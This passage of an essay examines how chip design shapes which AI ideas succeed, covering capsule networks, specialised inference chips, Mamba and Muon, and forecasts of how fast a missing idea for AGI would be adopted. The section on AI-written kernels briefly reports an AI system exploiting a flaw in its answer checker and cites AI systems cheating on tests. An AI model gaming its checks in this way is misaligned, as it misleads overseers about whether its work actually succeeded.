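Each vote is a tiny matrix multiplication, and an image needs a huge number of them. If a chip multiplies matrices in 16-by-16 blocks and a program pads each 4-by-4 matrix with zeros to fit, only one in 64 of the chip's multiplications is useful. The rounds of routing also can't run at the same time, because each needs the result of the previous one. *CapsAcc* (2018) timed an earlier type of capsule network on a GPU and found that the layer with routing was about ten times slower than the layers before it. The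 slowest step was "squashing", which shrinks each capsule's list of numbers to a length below one.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Google researchers Barham and Isard described their attempt to run a capsule model. The model needed about a quarter of the FLOP and a sixteenth of the weights of their convolutional network, according to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022). Yet it ran significantly slower in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, and it ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

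The operations ran reasonably well on a CPU. On GPUs and TPUs, Barham and Isard had two options, both bad. The first was to have a tool generate a new kernel, but such tools handled only small pieces of code and often produced slow results. Even for an ordinary convolution, one hour-long search produced a kernel eight times slower than the best available. Another search took about 17 minutes to beat a hand-tuned kernel, but a model needs many kernels, and researchers change their models often.

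The other option was to build capsules from operations the frameworks already supported. This was easier and faster, but the program copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than necessary, partly because each ready-made kernel requires its numbers in a particular order in memory, so a framework has to keep reordering them between kernels.

Much of this was therefore a software problem. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) treated the votes as many small matrix multiplications and used special GPU code to make them about four times faster. This didn't require a new chip, but it came four years after the first capsule network attracted wide interest.

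### Did capsules deserve to win?

An idea that runs badly on GPUs may also have flaws of its own. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that capsule networks failed because of such flaws. The best capsule model they knew of classified 60.07% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while leading transformers and convolutional networks reached about 90%.

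Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 versions of the original capsule network design to see whether capsules assemble parts into wholes. In one test, ten networks with five layers of capsules recognised shifted and distorted digits with 99.2% accuracy. In the middle layers, each capsule sent its output to almost the same place whatever the image showed, so the routing did very little. Many capsules had also stopped responding to anything, and only about six of the 16 in the fourth layer were still active. The researchers attribute this to an error signal that shrinks as it passes back through the layers.

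These faults appeared in small networks on easy images, where slow hardware was hardly the obstacle. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) also found that routing could make a network less robust, and that a simple convolutional network with a few borrowed components did better than capsules.

A defender of capsules could reply that early deep networks also had a shrinking error signal, and that researchers fixed it after years of experiments. Capsule researchers could run fewer experiments because each one was slow. That is possible, but it would be a mistake to count capsules as a good idea that failed because of hardware. They are good evidence for the narrower claim that a model can need a quarter as many floating-point operations as another and still run more slowly.

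*Learning with Capsules* also points out that capsules resemble the transformer. Attention compares lists of numbers and gives more weight to those that match, much as routing favours votes that agree. If the survey is right, part of the idea behind capsules did succeed in the transformer, which is made almost entirely of large matrix multiplications.

### Fast lanes and slow lanes

An idea that suits only ordinary processors may fall further behind every year. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) explain why in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. Early computers were worth the price for only a few uses, such as military and space projects, but as prices fell, one industry after another began to buy them.

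Specialisation can reverse this cycle. When buyers with a profitable use switch to specialised chips, they stop paying for improvements to general-purpose ones. General-purpose chips then improve more slowly, which gives the next group of buyers a reason to switch. Thompson and Spanuth predict a split between "fast lane" applications, which run on powerful specialised chips, and "slow lane" applications, which stay on general-purpose ones.

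Ordinary chips are improving more slowly, which makes many more special chips worth building. If ordinary chips take ten years to double in speed instead of three, a special chip that starts out twice as fast stays ahead for ten years.

Today's chips favor neural networks, and they may now be splitting into separate designs for training models and for running them for customers. The two jobs put different demands on a chip. Patel and Singh say Google's next TPU generation will reportedly come in a separate version for each. In December 2025 NVIDIA licensed the chip company Groq's technology for running models, reportedly for about $20 billion. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of capacity for running models from another chip company, Cerebras. If the money from running models moved to chips that do nothing else, GPUs could lose sales that pay for their flexibility.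 That has not happened on a large scale, and GPUs still bring in most AI chip revenue.

### From the GPU to a chip with one model

The table lists hardware in rough order of flexibility.

| Hardware | What the user can change | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Almost any program | Few calculations at once |
| GPU | Any parallel program, including new kernels | Much faster at dense matrix multiplication than at anything else |
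| Google TPU | Any model built from operations on large arrays | Irregular operations waste most of the chip |
| Groq LPU | Models that a compiler can schedule in full beforehand | 230 megabytes of memory per chip |
| Etched Sohu | The weights and sizes of a transformer | Transformers only |
| Taalas HC1 | Small adjustments to one model | The model's weights are part of the circuits |

FPGAs are hard to place in this order because users can rewire their circuits to suit almost any idea, but programming them is slow and difficult. According to Patel and Singh, one FPGA system ran a 7-billion-weight language model with six times the energy efficiency of an older NVIDIA GPU.

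Etched, an American startup, said in 2024 that its Sohu chip could not run convolutional networks or LSTMs. Taalas, a Canadian startup, went further in February 2026 with a chip that runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The company reported about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user and said it could turn a new model into a chip in two months because most of the design stays the same. It also said it had spent only $30 million on its first product, which is at the bottom of Hooker's range.

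Researchers could still train and test new ideas on GPUs, since both chips are for running finished models. The chips would affect new ideas later, through the price of running them. Suppose a fixed chip runs a transformer at a tenth of the cost of a GPU, and somebody invents a model that needs only a third as much calculation. Running the new model on a GPU would still cost more than three times as much as running the transformer on the fixed chip.

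Flexibility alone has not been enough to sell chips either. Graphcore, a British company, made a processor whose many small cores could each follow their own instructions, which should suit ideas that need irregular computation. Patel and Singh note that the company struggled commercially until another company bought it in 2024. Chips similar to NVIDIA's have trouble too. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than NVIDIA's H100, at 1,307 trillion FLOP per second against about 990 trillion, but in independent tests it reached only about 620 trillion and was slower than the H100, mainly because its software was less mature.

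### The case that today's chips are flexible enough

Lu (2026) argues in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* that growing demand for AI should push designers away from very specialized chips. In Lu's model, a share S of the work keeps producing better results with more computing power but changes too quickly for fixed circuits. The remaining share, 1 − S, is stable, and specialized circuits do it R times as efficiently as programmable ones.

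Suppose a designer turns a small fraction x of the programmable circuits into special ones. The stable work speeds up, which saves about (1 − S)(R − 1)x of the total time. The changing work has fewer circuits, which adds about Sx. The swap is worthwhile only if the saving is larger than the loss, which works out to

R > 1/(1 − S)

If 90% of the work keeps changing, special circuits must be more than ten times as efficient. At 95%, the threshold is 20 times.

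Lu also points out that graphics chips became steadily more programmable, and that Google built its TPU around matrix arithmetic in general rather than one kind of network. The same line of chips could therefore serve models that nobody had thought of when its first chip came out.

This is a good argument against expecting the whole industry to build single-model chips, but it is less reassuring for someone with an unusual idea. Lu uses "programmable" to mean able to keep up with the mainstream as it changes, and says explicitly that the word now covers the transformer. A chip can be very programmable in that sense and still be terrible at running an idea outside the mainstream. The model also assumes that the changing work runs on programmable circuits, so it doesn't show how well those circuits would run a new kind of work.

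The more practical reply to Hooker is that people can usually rewrite an idea to suit the chip. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, in their essay for Computer Architecture Today, compare this to the standard computer science technique of restating a new problem as an old one. A task expressed as a chain of matrix multiplications benefits from decades of work on compilers and chips. But they add that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be expressed this way.

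### How Mamba became matrix multiplication

State-space models are a good test of what happens to an idea when people rewrite it. Like an LSTM, such a model reads a text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. In simplified form, each step is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

yₜ = cₜ · hₜ

where x is the input, h is the memory and y is the output. The model uses a to decide how much of the memory to keep, b to decide how to write the new input into it, and c to decide what to read out.

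In earlier state-space models, a, b and c were the same at every step, so a computer could process the whole text at once as one long convolution. *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, let them depend on the input, so the model could remember an important word and ignore a filler word. This improved the model but ruled out the convolution.

They got the parallelism back with a different trick. Two steps in a row give

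h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

which has the same form as one step. A computer can therefore merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and get through 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. Gu and Dao also wrote a kernel that kept the memory h in the small, fast storage on the chip itself and recalculated some values instead of saving them. It ran 20 to 40 times faster than a standard PyTorch version of the same calculation. Dao had earlier led the work on FlashAttention, so he was unusually well qualified to write it. Most people with an idea like this would have had only the slow version.

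Mamba still could not use the tensor cores, because merging steps is not matrix multiplication. In 2024 Dao and Gu fixed this in Mamba-2 by restricting the model. In Mamba, each number in the memory could fade at its own rate. In Mamba-2, all the numbers in one section of the memory share a single rate, so a is just one number. Writing out all the steps then gives

yₜ = Σ (cₜ · bₛ)(aₜaₜ₋₁ ⋯ aₛ₊₁)xₛ

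where the sum runs over every position s up to t. This is very close to attention. The c's act as queries, the b's as keys and the x's as values, and the product of the a's makes older words count for less.

Calculating this for every pair of positions would be slow on long texts, so Mamba-2 cuts the text into blocks. It uses matrix multiplication inside each block and passes only the memory from one block to the next. If the blocks, the memory and the input sections all have length 64, this method takes about a third more multiplications than going step by step. But tensor cores do these multiplications so much faster that Dao and Gu reported a speed-up of two to eight times over Mamba's kernel. The faster method also let them use a much larger memory, with 64 to 256 numbers per channel instead of 16.

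### What the rewriting kept

Mamba-2 kept the main attractions, a fixed-size memory and the ability to select what to store in it. It gave up the separate fading rates but seems to have lost little, since the larger memory more than made up for the loss in predicting text.

Both versions also lack an LSTM's ability to flip the sign of its memory. A model can use this to tell whether a text contains an odd or even number of ones, by flipping the sign whenever it reads a one. In Mamba and Mamba-2, the value of a always lies between zero and one, so it can shrink the memory but never flip it. The first rewriting thus kept only the part of the idea that fitted. Mamba-3 (2026) recovered some of the rest, including this ability, by letting the memory rotate, after its developers found a way to calculate the rotations with methods already common in transformers.

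State-space layers have since become common in large models, usually alongside attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B (2025) has 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2026) use three layers of a related step-by-step design for each attention layer. These models keep some attention layers because the other layers' fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text. The other layers save memory because they don't store keys and values for every earlier token.

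This history suggests that GPUs don't prevent every alternative to the transformer from succeeding. Large companies were using Mamba's successors within about two years of Mamba itself. But Mamba was a fairly easy case, because its memory changes only by multiplication and addition, which lets its steps merge neatly. An LSTM also passes its memory through an S-shaped function at each step, so its steps don't merge this way, and Danieli and colleagues needed repeated approximations to train one in parallel.

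### Can AI write the missing kernels?

If the obstacle is software, AI models may be able to remove it. *KernelBench* (February 2025) tested whether models could write faster GPU code for 250 PyTorch tasks. The best models produced a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch on fewer than 20% of them. The same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, then admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the program that checked the answers. In May, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

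By 2026, AI agents could write specialised programs cheaply. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of logic problems. Writing each solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. On problems the agent had not seen, the solvers were on average about five times as fast as leading general ones, including the time to check the answers. Many did not use the usual methods at all. One detected that its formulas described rooks on a chessboard, and proved them impossible to satisfy by showing that there were more rooks than rows.

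These solvers run on ordinary processors, so they are only indirect evidence about GPU kernels. They also had a big advantage, because a separate program can check a SAT answer with certainty. A kernel usually has to pass tests instead, and Green and colleagues cite several cases in which AI systems cheated on such tests. Still, a researcher with a new idea normally has a slow version that works, and can compare the fast kernel with it on many inputs. If writing a good kernel costs tens or hundreds of dollars, far fewer ideas should fail because of bad code. A custom kernel can remove waste like the hundredfold excess of copying that Barham and Isard described.

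Well-funded ideas also need their software adapted to new chips. Patel and Singh report that FlashAttention-2 reached 50–73% of peak speed on NVIDIA's A100 but only about 35% on the next generation, the H100, until experts rewrote it. An obscure method without such experts would have fallen behind.

However, a better kernel can't add circuits for an operation that the chip's designers left out, or make memory deliver single scattered numbers as efficiently as whole blocks. Neighbouring kernels will also still require their data in the same order, unless an agent rewrites the entire program.

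Energy is another limit. In a chip of the type Patel and Singh describe, fetching a 64-bit number from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a calculation takes only a few. Fetching takes about two picojoules per calculation if a program uses each number a thousand times, but about a thousand times as much if it uses each number once, however good its code is.

### Chips that work differently

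Some researchers want to avoid moving data by doing the calculation where it is stored. Processing-in-memory chips do simple arithmetic inside the memory itself, and Patel and Singh consider them the most promising remedy in the near term. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely, with units that stay inactive until a signal arrives. Photonic chips calculate with light. Patel and Singh judge that neither of these last two types is ready to run the largest models.

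Hooker doubted in 2020 that hardware projects with no immediate commercial use would get enough money. She noted that hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop, and that even large public programmes, such as a $1.5 billion DARPA effort, spent far less than industry.

Demand for today's models may unintentionally fund some of the hardware a different idea needs, as demand for games once funded GPUs. A language model that generates text for one user reads all its weights for each token and uses each weight once, so its makers want faster memory. NVIDIA's H200 has the same calculating speed as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth. A program therefore needs only about 206 calculations per byte read from memory to use the chip's full calculating speed, compared with 295 on the H100. Any method that does few calculations on each number benefits, provided that it reads its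 data in long, sequential runs.

### The ideas that would suffer most

Premise 4 is fairly safe for ideas that people can rewrite as operations on large arrays, even if the rewriting takes a few years. It is much weaker for ideas that lose their main advantage when rewritten this way.

Irregular branching is one such property. An NVIDIA GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and all the threads in a group carry out the same instruction. If they need to follow 32 different paths, the group must take them one after another, and each thread is idle most of the time. But branching can also make an algorithm much faster. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg cite the k-d tree, which sorts points into branches so that a search for the nearest one can skip most of the rest. They say its speed-up is similar to hardware's 30,000-fold gain between the 1980s and 2020.

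A chip that works in blocks cannot skip scattered zeros, so fine-grained sparsity is at a disadvantage. The form of sparsity that became popular is mixture of experts, in which the model skips whole sub-networks and runs the rest as ordinary dense matrices. An idea that needed to pick out individual connections for each input would not get the same benefit.

Strictly sequential updates are a problem when nobody can merge or approximate the steps. Danieli and colleagues' method needed only three rounds of approximation on LSTMs, but a system in which tiny changes grow quickly might need so many rounds that running the steps in order would be faster, and more parallel circuits would then not help.

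Continual local learning may be the most important of these properties, because people learn this way. Hooker points out that the brain changes its connections through local updates rather than one global correction, and that it keeps old skills while it learns new ones. Today, a company can serve 512 users of a model with 7 billion weights together because they share the same weights. A Rubin GPU at peak speed would need about 1.8 milliseconds to produce one token for each of them. If the model changed all its weights as it talked to each user, every user would need a separate set. The chip would then have to read 14 gigabytes for each user, or about 7 terabytes in total, which would take around 370 milliseconds. That is roughly 200 times slower, and no single GPU could hold all the weights.

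Engineers would probably respond by keeping one shared model and giving each user a small set of changes, which GPUs can handle well. That might be enough, but if the benefit of continual learning came from letting experience change the whole network, this version would perform badly, and researchers could easily conclude that continual learning itself did not work.

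## How fast would a missing idea for AGI be adopted once found?

Even if every past delay was a wait for hardware, something else could hold up the next idea. AlexNet's approach spread within months partly because the photographs, programming tools and cheap chips it needed were already available by 2012. To spread as quickly, a new idea has to run well on existing chips, prove useful in an experiment that somebody can afford, and need no data, training environments or tools that people have yet to build. Premise 4 of the pacing argument, that compute is abundant and flexible, covers the chips and perhaps the cost of the experiment, but not the data, training environments or tools.

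### Chips that suit the idea

Muon, a rival to AdamW for adjusting a network's weights, suits GPUs very well. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats the correction to a whole weight matrix as one object. Such a correction usually affects the layer's output strongly for a few input patterns and weakly for the rest. Muon makes these effects about equally strong.

The textbook way to do this is to work out each pattern explicitly, which is slow on a GPU. *muon optimizer for dummies*, a blogger's introduction, describes a shortcut called the Newton–Schulz method that needs only matrix multiplication. The simplest version replaces the correction X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which changes each pattern's strength from s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeating this step raises a strength of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a faster version that includes a fifth power.

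A program that copied the brain one connection at a time would be very poorly suited to GPUs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of that year could run human-level AI at human speed. He considered 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a very conservative upper limit on what it would need, and the PC's RTX 4090 graphics card can nearly reach that speed. A commenter objected that the card does so only for dense matrix multiplication, while the brain's signals are very sparse.

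The roofline model shows roughly how much this matters. The card's memory supplies about a trillion bytes per second. If each of 10¹⁴ signals needed its own two-byte weight from memory, the card would take about 200 seconds to simulate one second of thought, even if it could read all the weights in order. Byrnes's estimate depends on somebody finding a version of the brain's method that suits the card, though that version needn't copy the brain this literally.

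### An affordable demonstration

Muon was also quick and cheap to test, so anyone who doubted it could check it over a weekend. *Muon optimizer*, the project's software page, lists a record of 2.6 seconds on one A100 for training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It also lists a transformer that matched the largest version of GPT-2 after $175 of training.

Multi-head latent attention, a design by the Chinese company DeepSeek, was much harder for outsiders to test. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. DeepSeek's design stores one short list of numbers, c, and each key is a learned matrix U times c. To compare a query q with a key, the chip can use

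q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

so it never has to rebuild the key. DeepSeek-V2, the first model with this design, stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, including a few that mark the token's position. Ordinary attention of the same size would store 32,768.

Anyone can calculate that memory saving on paper, but showing that a large model still learns well with such compressed lists is much harder. By Barnett's estimate of the compute involved, the experiments would take a typical academic with four A100s over six years, so an outsider with the same idea could probably have presented only the memory calculation.

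### Data, environments and tools

Models that use Muon or latent attention can train on the same text as models that use the methods these replace. Text would not be enough for an AI that learned to run a company by running companies, because it would need real or simulated companies to practise on. No simulation is realistic enough to teach it how customers and employees react over several years, and practising on real companies would be slow and expensive.

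Cindy Wu, a critic whom Dwarkesh Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), thinks most of the remaining work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without cheating. She argues that the hard part lies in the data and environments. Patel replies that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods often transfer. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but both proved useful far more widely.

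Patel's examples are good evidence that people could recognise a better learning method without an environment for every job, but weaker evidence that the method could then learn every job without one. He also says that public training text improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without knowing much about other fields. That would shorten the wait for text, but not the wait for several years of realistic business experience.

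### Three recent ideas

The table measures the delay from the first public description of an idea to its use in a large released model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, was the first to use Muon at this scale.

| Idea | First described | Large released model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 (236 billion weights), May 2024 | None |
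| The same, at another company | May 2024 | Kimi K2 (1 trillion weights), July 2025 | 14 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | Moonlight (16 billion weights), February 2025 | 4 months |
| Muon, with changes | October 2024 | Kimi K2 (1 trillion weights), July 2025 | 9 months |
| Shampoo | February 2018 | None widely known when Muon appeared | More than 6 years |

DeepSeek's delay of zero is slightly misleading because the company announced the idea and the model together, so the figure excludes the months of private work beforehand. Moonshot's 14 months are a better guide to how long an idea takes to spread between companies.

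Moonshot had to change Muon before it worked well in a large model. *MuonAll* (2025) describes two additions: a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step and an adjustment to step sizes. The adjustment is simple to derive. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the squares of the entries in Muon's correction sum to about the smaller of A and B, so a typical entry is about 1/√max(A, B). For a matrix of any shape, multiplying by 0.2√max(A, B) brings a typical entry to about 0.2, which is about the size of AdamW's steps. PyTorch now includes Muon with this option, and according to its documentation, people can keep the learning rate they tuned for AdamW.

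Splitting the work across many chips was harder. Muon's inventors estimated that it would add only 0.5% to the computation in a training run like that of Llama 3 405B. *Dion* (2025) argues that the real figure would have been higher, because the estimate assumes that no two chips repeat the same work, and the version of Muon available at the time could not avoid such repetition. By July 2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) had reported that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion weights, and improved further with larger batches. This is evidence against the earlier extrapolation in which Muon fell behind at 7 billion weights, although these models used only 3 or 8 billion of their weights for each token.

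Shampoo is a fair comparison because, like its close relative Muon, it treats a weight matrix as a whole. It was also one of the rules that kept a lead of about 1.4 times over AdamW in the tests by Qiu and colleagues. But it has to calculate roots of large matrices, which needs high precision and is poorly suited to accelerators. In 2020 a Google team got it working on large networks by moving that step to the CPUs attached to the accelerators. Few others had the engineers to do this, and AdamW was still the default in 2024. The two cases suggest that an idea can spread in months if it comes in a version that suits the chips, but can otherwise take years, even when compute is plentiful.

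Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay. Successful ideas are also much easier to find than good ideas that no laboratory tried, because descriptions of famous models name the successful ones and nobody keeps a list of the others. All three ideas also replace only part of an existing system. A laboratory can switch to Muon and keep its network, its training text and nearly all of its code. A missing idea for AGI might require replacing all of these. Mamba, which changed more of the network than Muon does, took up to two years to reach large companies' models even after its inventors had rewritten it for GPUs.

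### The hardware overhang forecast

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the simplest argument for fast adoption in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". If somebody finds a new approach in 2030, he argues, any leading company willing to bet on it could immediately give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. This implies a delay of months, or perhaps a year or two, between discovery and a capable system.

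His own list of landmarks puts the transformer in 2017 and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, in 2022. ChatGPT depended on both, which suggests that the five-year wait was at least partly for another idea and the work of applying it, not only for scaling.

Alexander also expects companies to ignore new approaches as long as language models keep improving with scale. If progress stalls, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have. Adoption would be fast once progress stalled, but some of those proposals could be many years old by then. An idea published in 2027, for example, might go unused until 2032 because the old method was still profitable.

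He also estimates how soon a new idea might appear, not just how soon companies would adopt it. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than x further years is t/(t + x). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. This estimate is very rough because it uses no information about AI except the date of the last advance.

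### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Byrnes expects a much more abrupt change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never reach AGI, but that a different, brain-like kind of AI will. He thinks training it would take about a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022. He estimates that a small group could take it from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in 0 to 2 years, with 0 to 30 person-years of work.

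His main evidence is the human cortex. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out random and can learn to do anything from farming to rocket design. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, so the algorithm can't be too complicated. Decades of research haven't explained how it works, so he concludes that at least one powerful and fairly simple idea is still missing.

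The abruptness comes from how such a system would learn. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, which makes it useful early, but Byrnes thinks this also limits how far it can go. A brain-like system would have to learn everything from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would be unimpressive for a long time, but Byrnes sees no reason why it would stop once it reached human level. Its developers could then make it bigger, run it faster and copy it.

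Byrnes's figure for compute would mean an enormous hardware overhang. A thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP he gives for training GPT-4 is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform in about two months. The 10²⁶ FLOP that MIT FutureTech estimates for one current Claude Opus model would be enough for 5,000 training runs of that size. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to afford the training once the method is known.

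However, his zero to two years start later than the period in the pacing claim. They begin when the new method is about to do something impressive, rather than when somebody first publishes the central idea. Before that, he expects the idea to be a niche interest, known for small demonstrations, and he thinks the new kind of AI will probably take 5 to 25 years to arrive. So his view allows for a long delay after discovery, followed by a very short one after the first striking result.

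A commenter on the essay argued that a weaker version of the method would come first and that people would combine it with language models. Somebody would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The commenter also noted that the core of a modern language model took many years to develop, even though it would fit into a 30-page guide.

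Mamba's history fits this reply, since companies that adopted its successors mostly mixed them with attention layers. The commenter suggests that early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. If better methods halved the requirement every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, closing that gap would take almost seven years. Byrnes thinks this rate would not apply, because he attributes language models' long series of improvements to their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute.

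The brain is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but much weaker evidence that the last stage of finding it would be quick, because the brain doesn't show how well a half-correct version of its algorithm would work. Byrnes bases his guess about the compute on his own views of what the brain calculates, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. Other people who expect large gains from software alone expect smaller ones than he does. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* predicted an improvement of 10 to 1,000 times before slow and expensive hardware changes became necessary, with a hundredfold gain over 6 to 12 months as the central case.

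### One gap after another

Several ideas could still be missing for AGI, rather than the single one the pacing argument refers to, and researchers might be unable to see the second until they had found the first. For example, when language models could barely write a paragraph, few people had reason to ask how a model should treat a user's request. Alexander's list goes from the transformer in 2017 to training on human preferences in 2022 and written-out reasoning in 2024. The Chinchilla correction to scaling laws is a smaller example, because the mistake it fixed mattered little until training runs were huge.

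Suppose three gaps remain, to be closed one after another, and each idea takes four years to find and six months to adopt. The whole process would take 13.5 years, and instant adoption would shorten it by only 1.5 years. Even if each idea spread as fast as Muon did, a capable system would arrive more than nine years after the first discovery. If AI systems made the search four times faster, the total would fall to 4.5 years. Under these assumptions, the speed at which people or machines find ideas matters much more than the speed at which companies adopt them.

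Nobody can count gaps that haven't been noticed yet, so this argument can't be used to predict a date, but it is a reason to distrust anyone who announces that the last idea has been found. Byrnes would reply that a brain-like system would have few gaps left once the main one was filled, because researchers could look up the brain's remaining tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

Making a system reliable can also take years after the last idea is in place. If a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A system that could notice and correct its mistakes, as people often do, would do better, but the calculation shows why an impressive demonstration can be a long way from a dependable product. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor,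 Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020.

On this view, the delay between discovery and a capable system could easily be ten years for work where errors are dangerous, and much shorter for work that people can check. Byrnes rejects the comparison with cars because he expects AGI to take up a new job as a person does, without an engineering team to adapt it. If he is right, the system would make itself reliable. But that ability is part of what the missing idea has to provide, so an early version may not have it.

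### From the laboratory to everyone else

A company can adopt an idea by changing a training program, while a hospital has to change how its staff work and who is responsible for mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that where safety matters, use lags decades behind invention.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of AI's effects will be limited less by those abilities than by how slowly people and organisations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and his colleagues want to know whether testing could become faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

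AI companies could adopt a new idea quickly even if other institutions adopt the resulting systems slowly. The idea could lead to a capable system within a year, and hospitals could still take 20 years to make full use of the system. Byrnes disagrees about what happens once such a system exists, because he expects a superintelligence to be able to act without waiting for any institution to adopt it.

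Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If the missing idea mainly improved open-ended work, companies would have trouble measuring its benefit in the laboratory and might be slow to recognise it. Patel's test with unfamiliar video games would detect some of these ideas, but perhaps not one that mainly improved judgement over several months.

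### If no new idea is needed

Many forecasters now expect current methods to lead to AGI, or at least to AI that can find whatever is missing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

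Their biggest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold. They also extended several recent trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. The simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. A missing idea that AI researchers could not find would break these trends, and we can't tell from recent progress whether there is one.

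Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar view with a different argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that much AI research consists of connecting existing ideas and testing them persistently, which AI now does very well in mathematics. His example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified attention as a way to make training more parallel. If so, the delay was partly a failure to combine known ideas, and a tireless AI researcher might have made it much shorter.

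Other forecasts from the same month vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

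If current methods are enough, there is no missing idea, so it isn't useful to forecast the time between discovering one and building a capable system. That delay still matters if an idea is missing and AI finds it. The LessWrong post *beliefs and position mid 2026* doubts that transformers alone can transform the economy but gives a 50% chance that they will find a better design by 2030. An AI able to do that could probably also write the kernels and run the first tests, which might cut adoption to weeks. If the design needed a new chip, adoption would still have to wait for a factory to make it.
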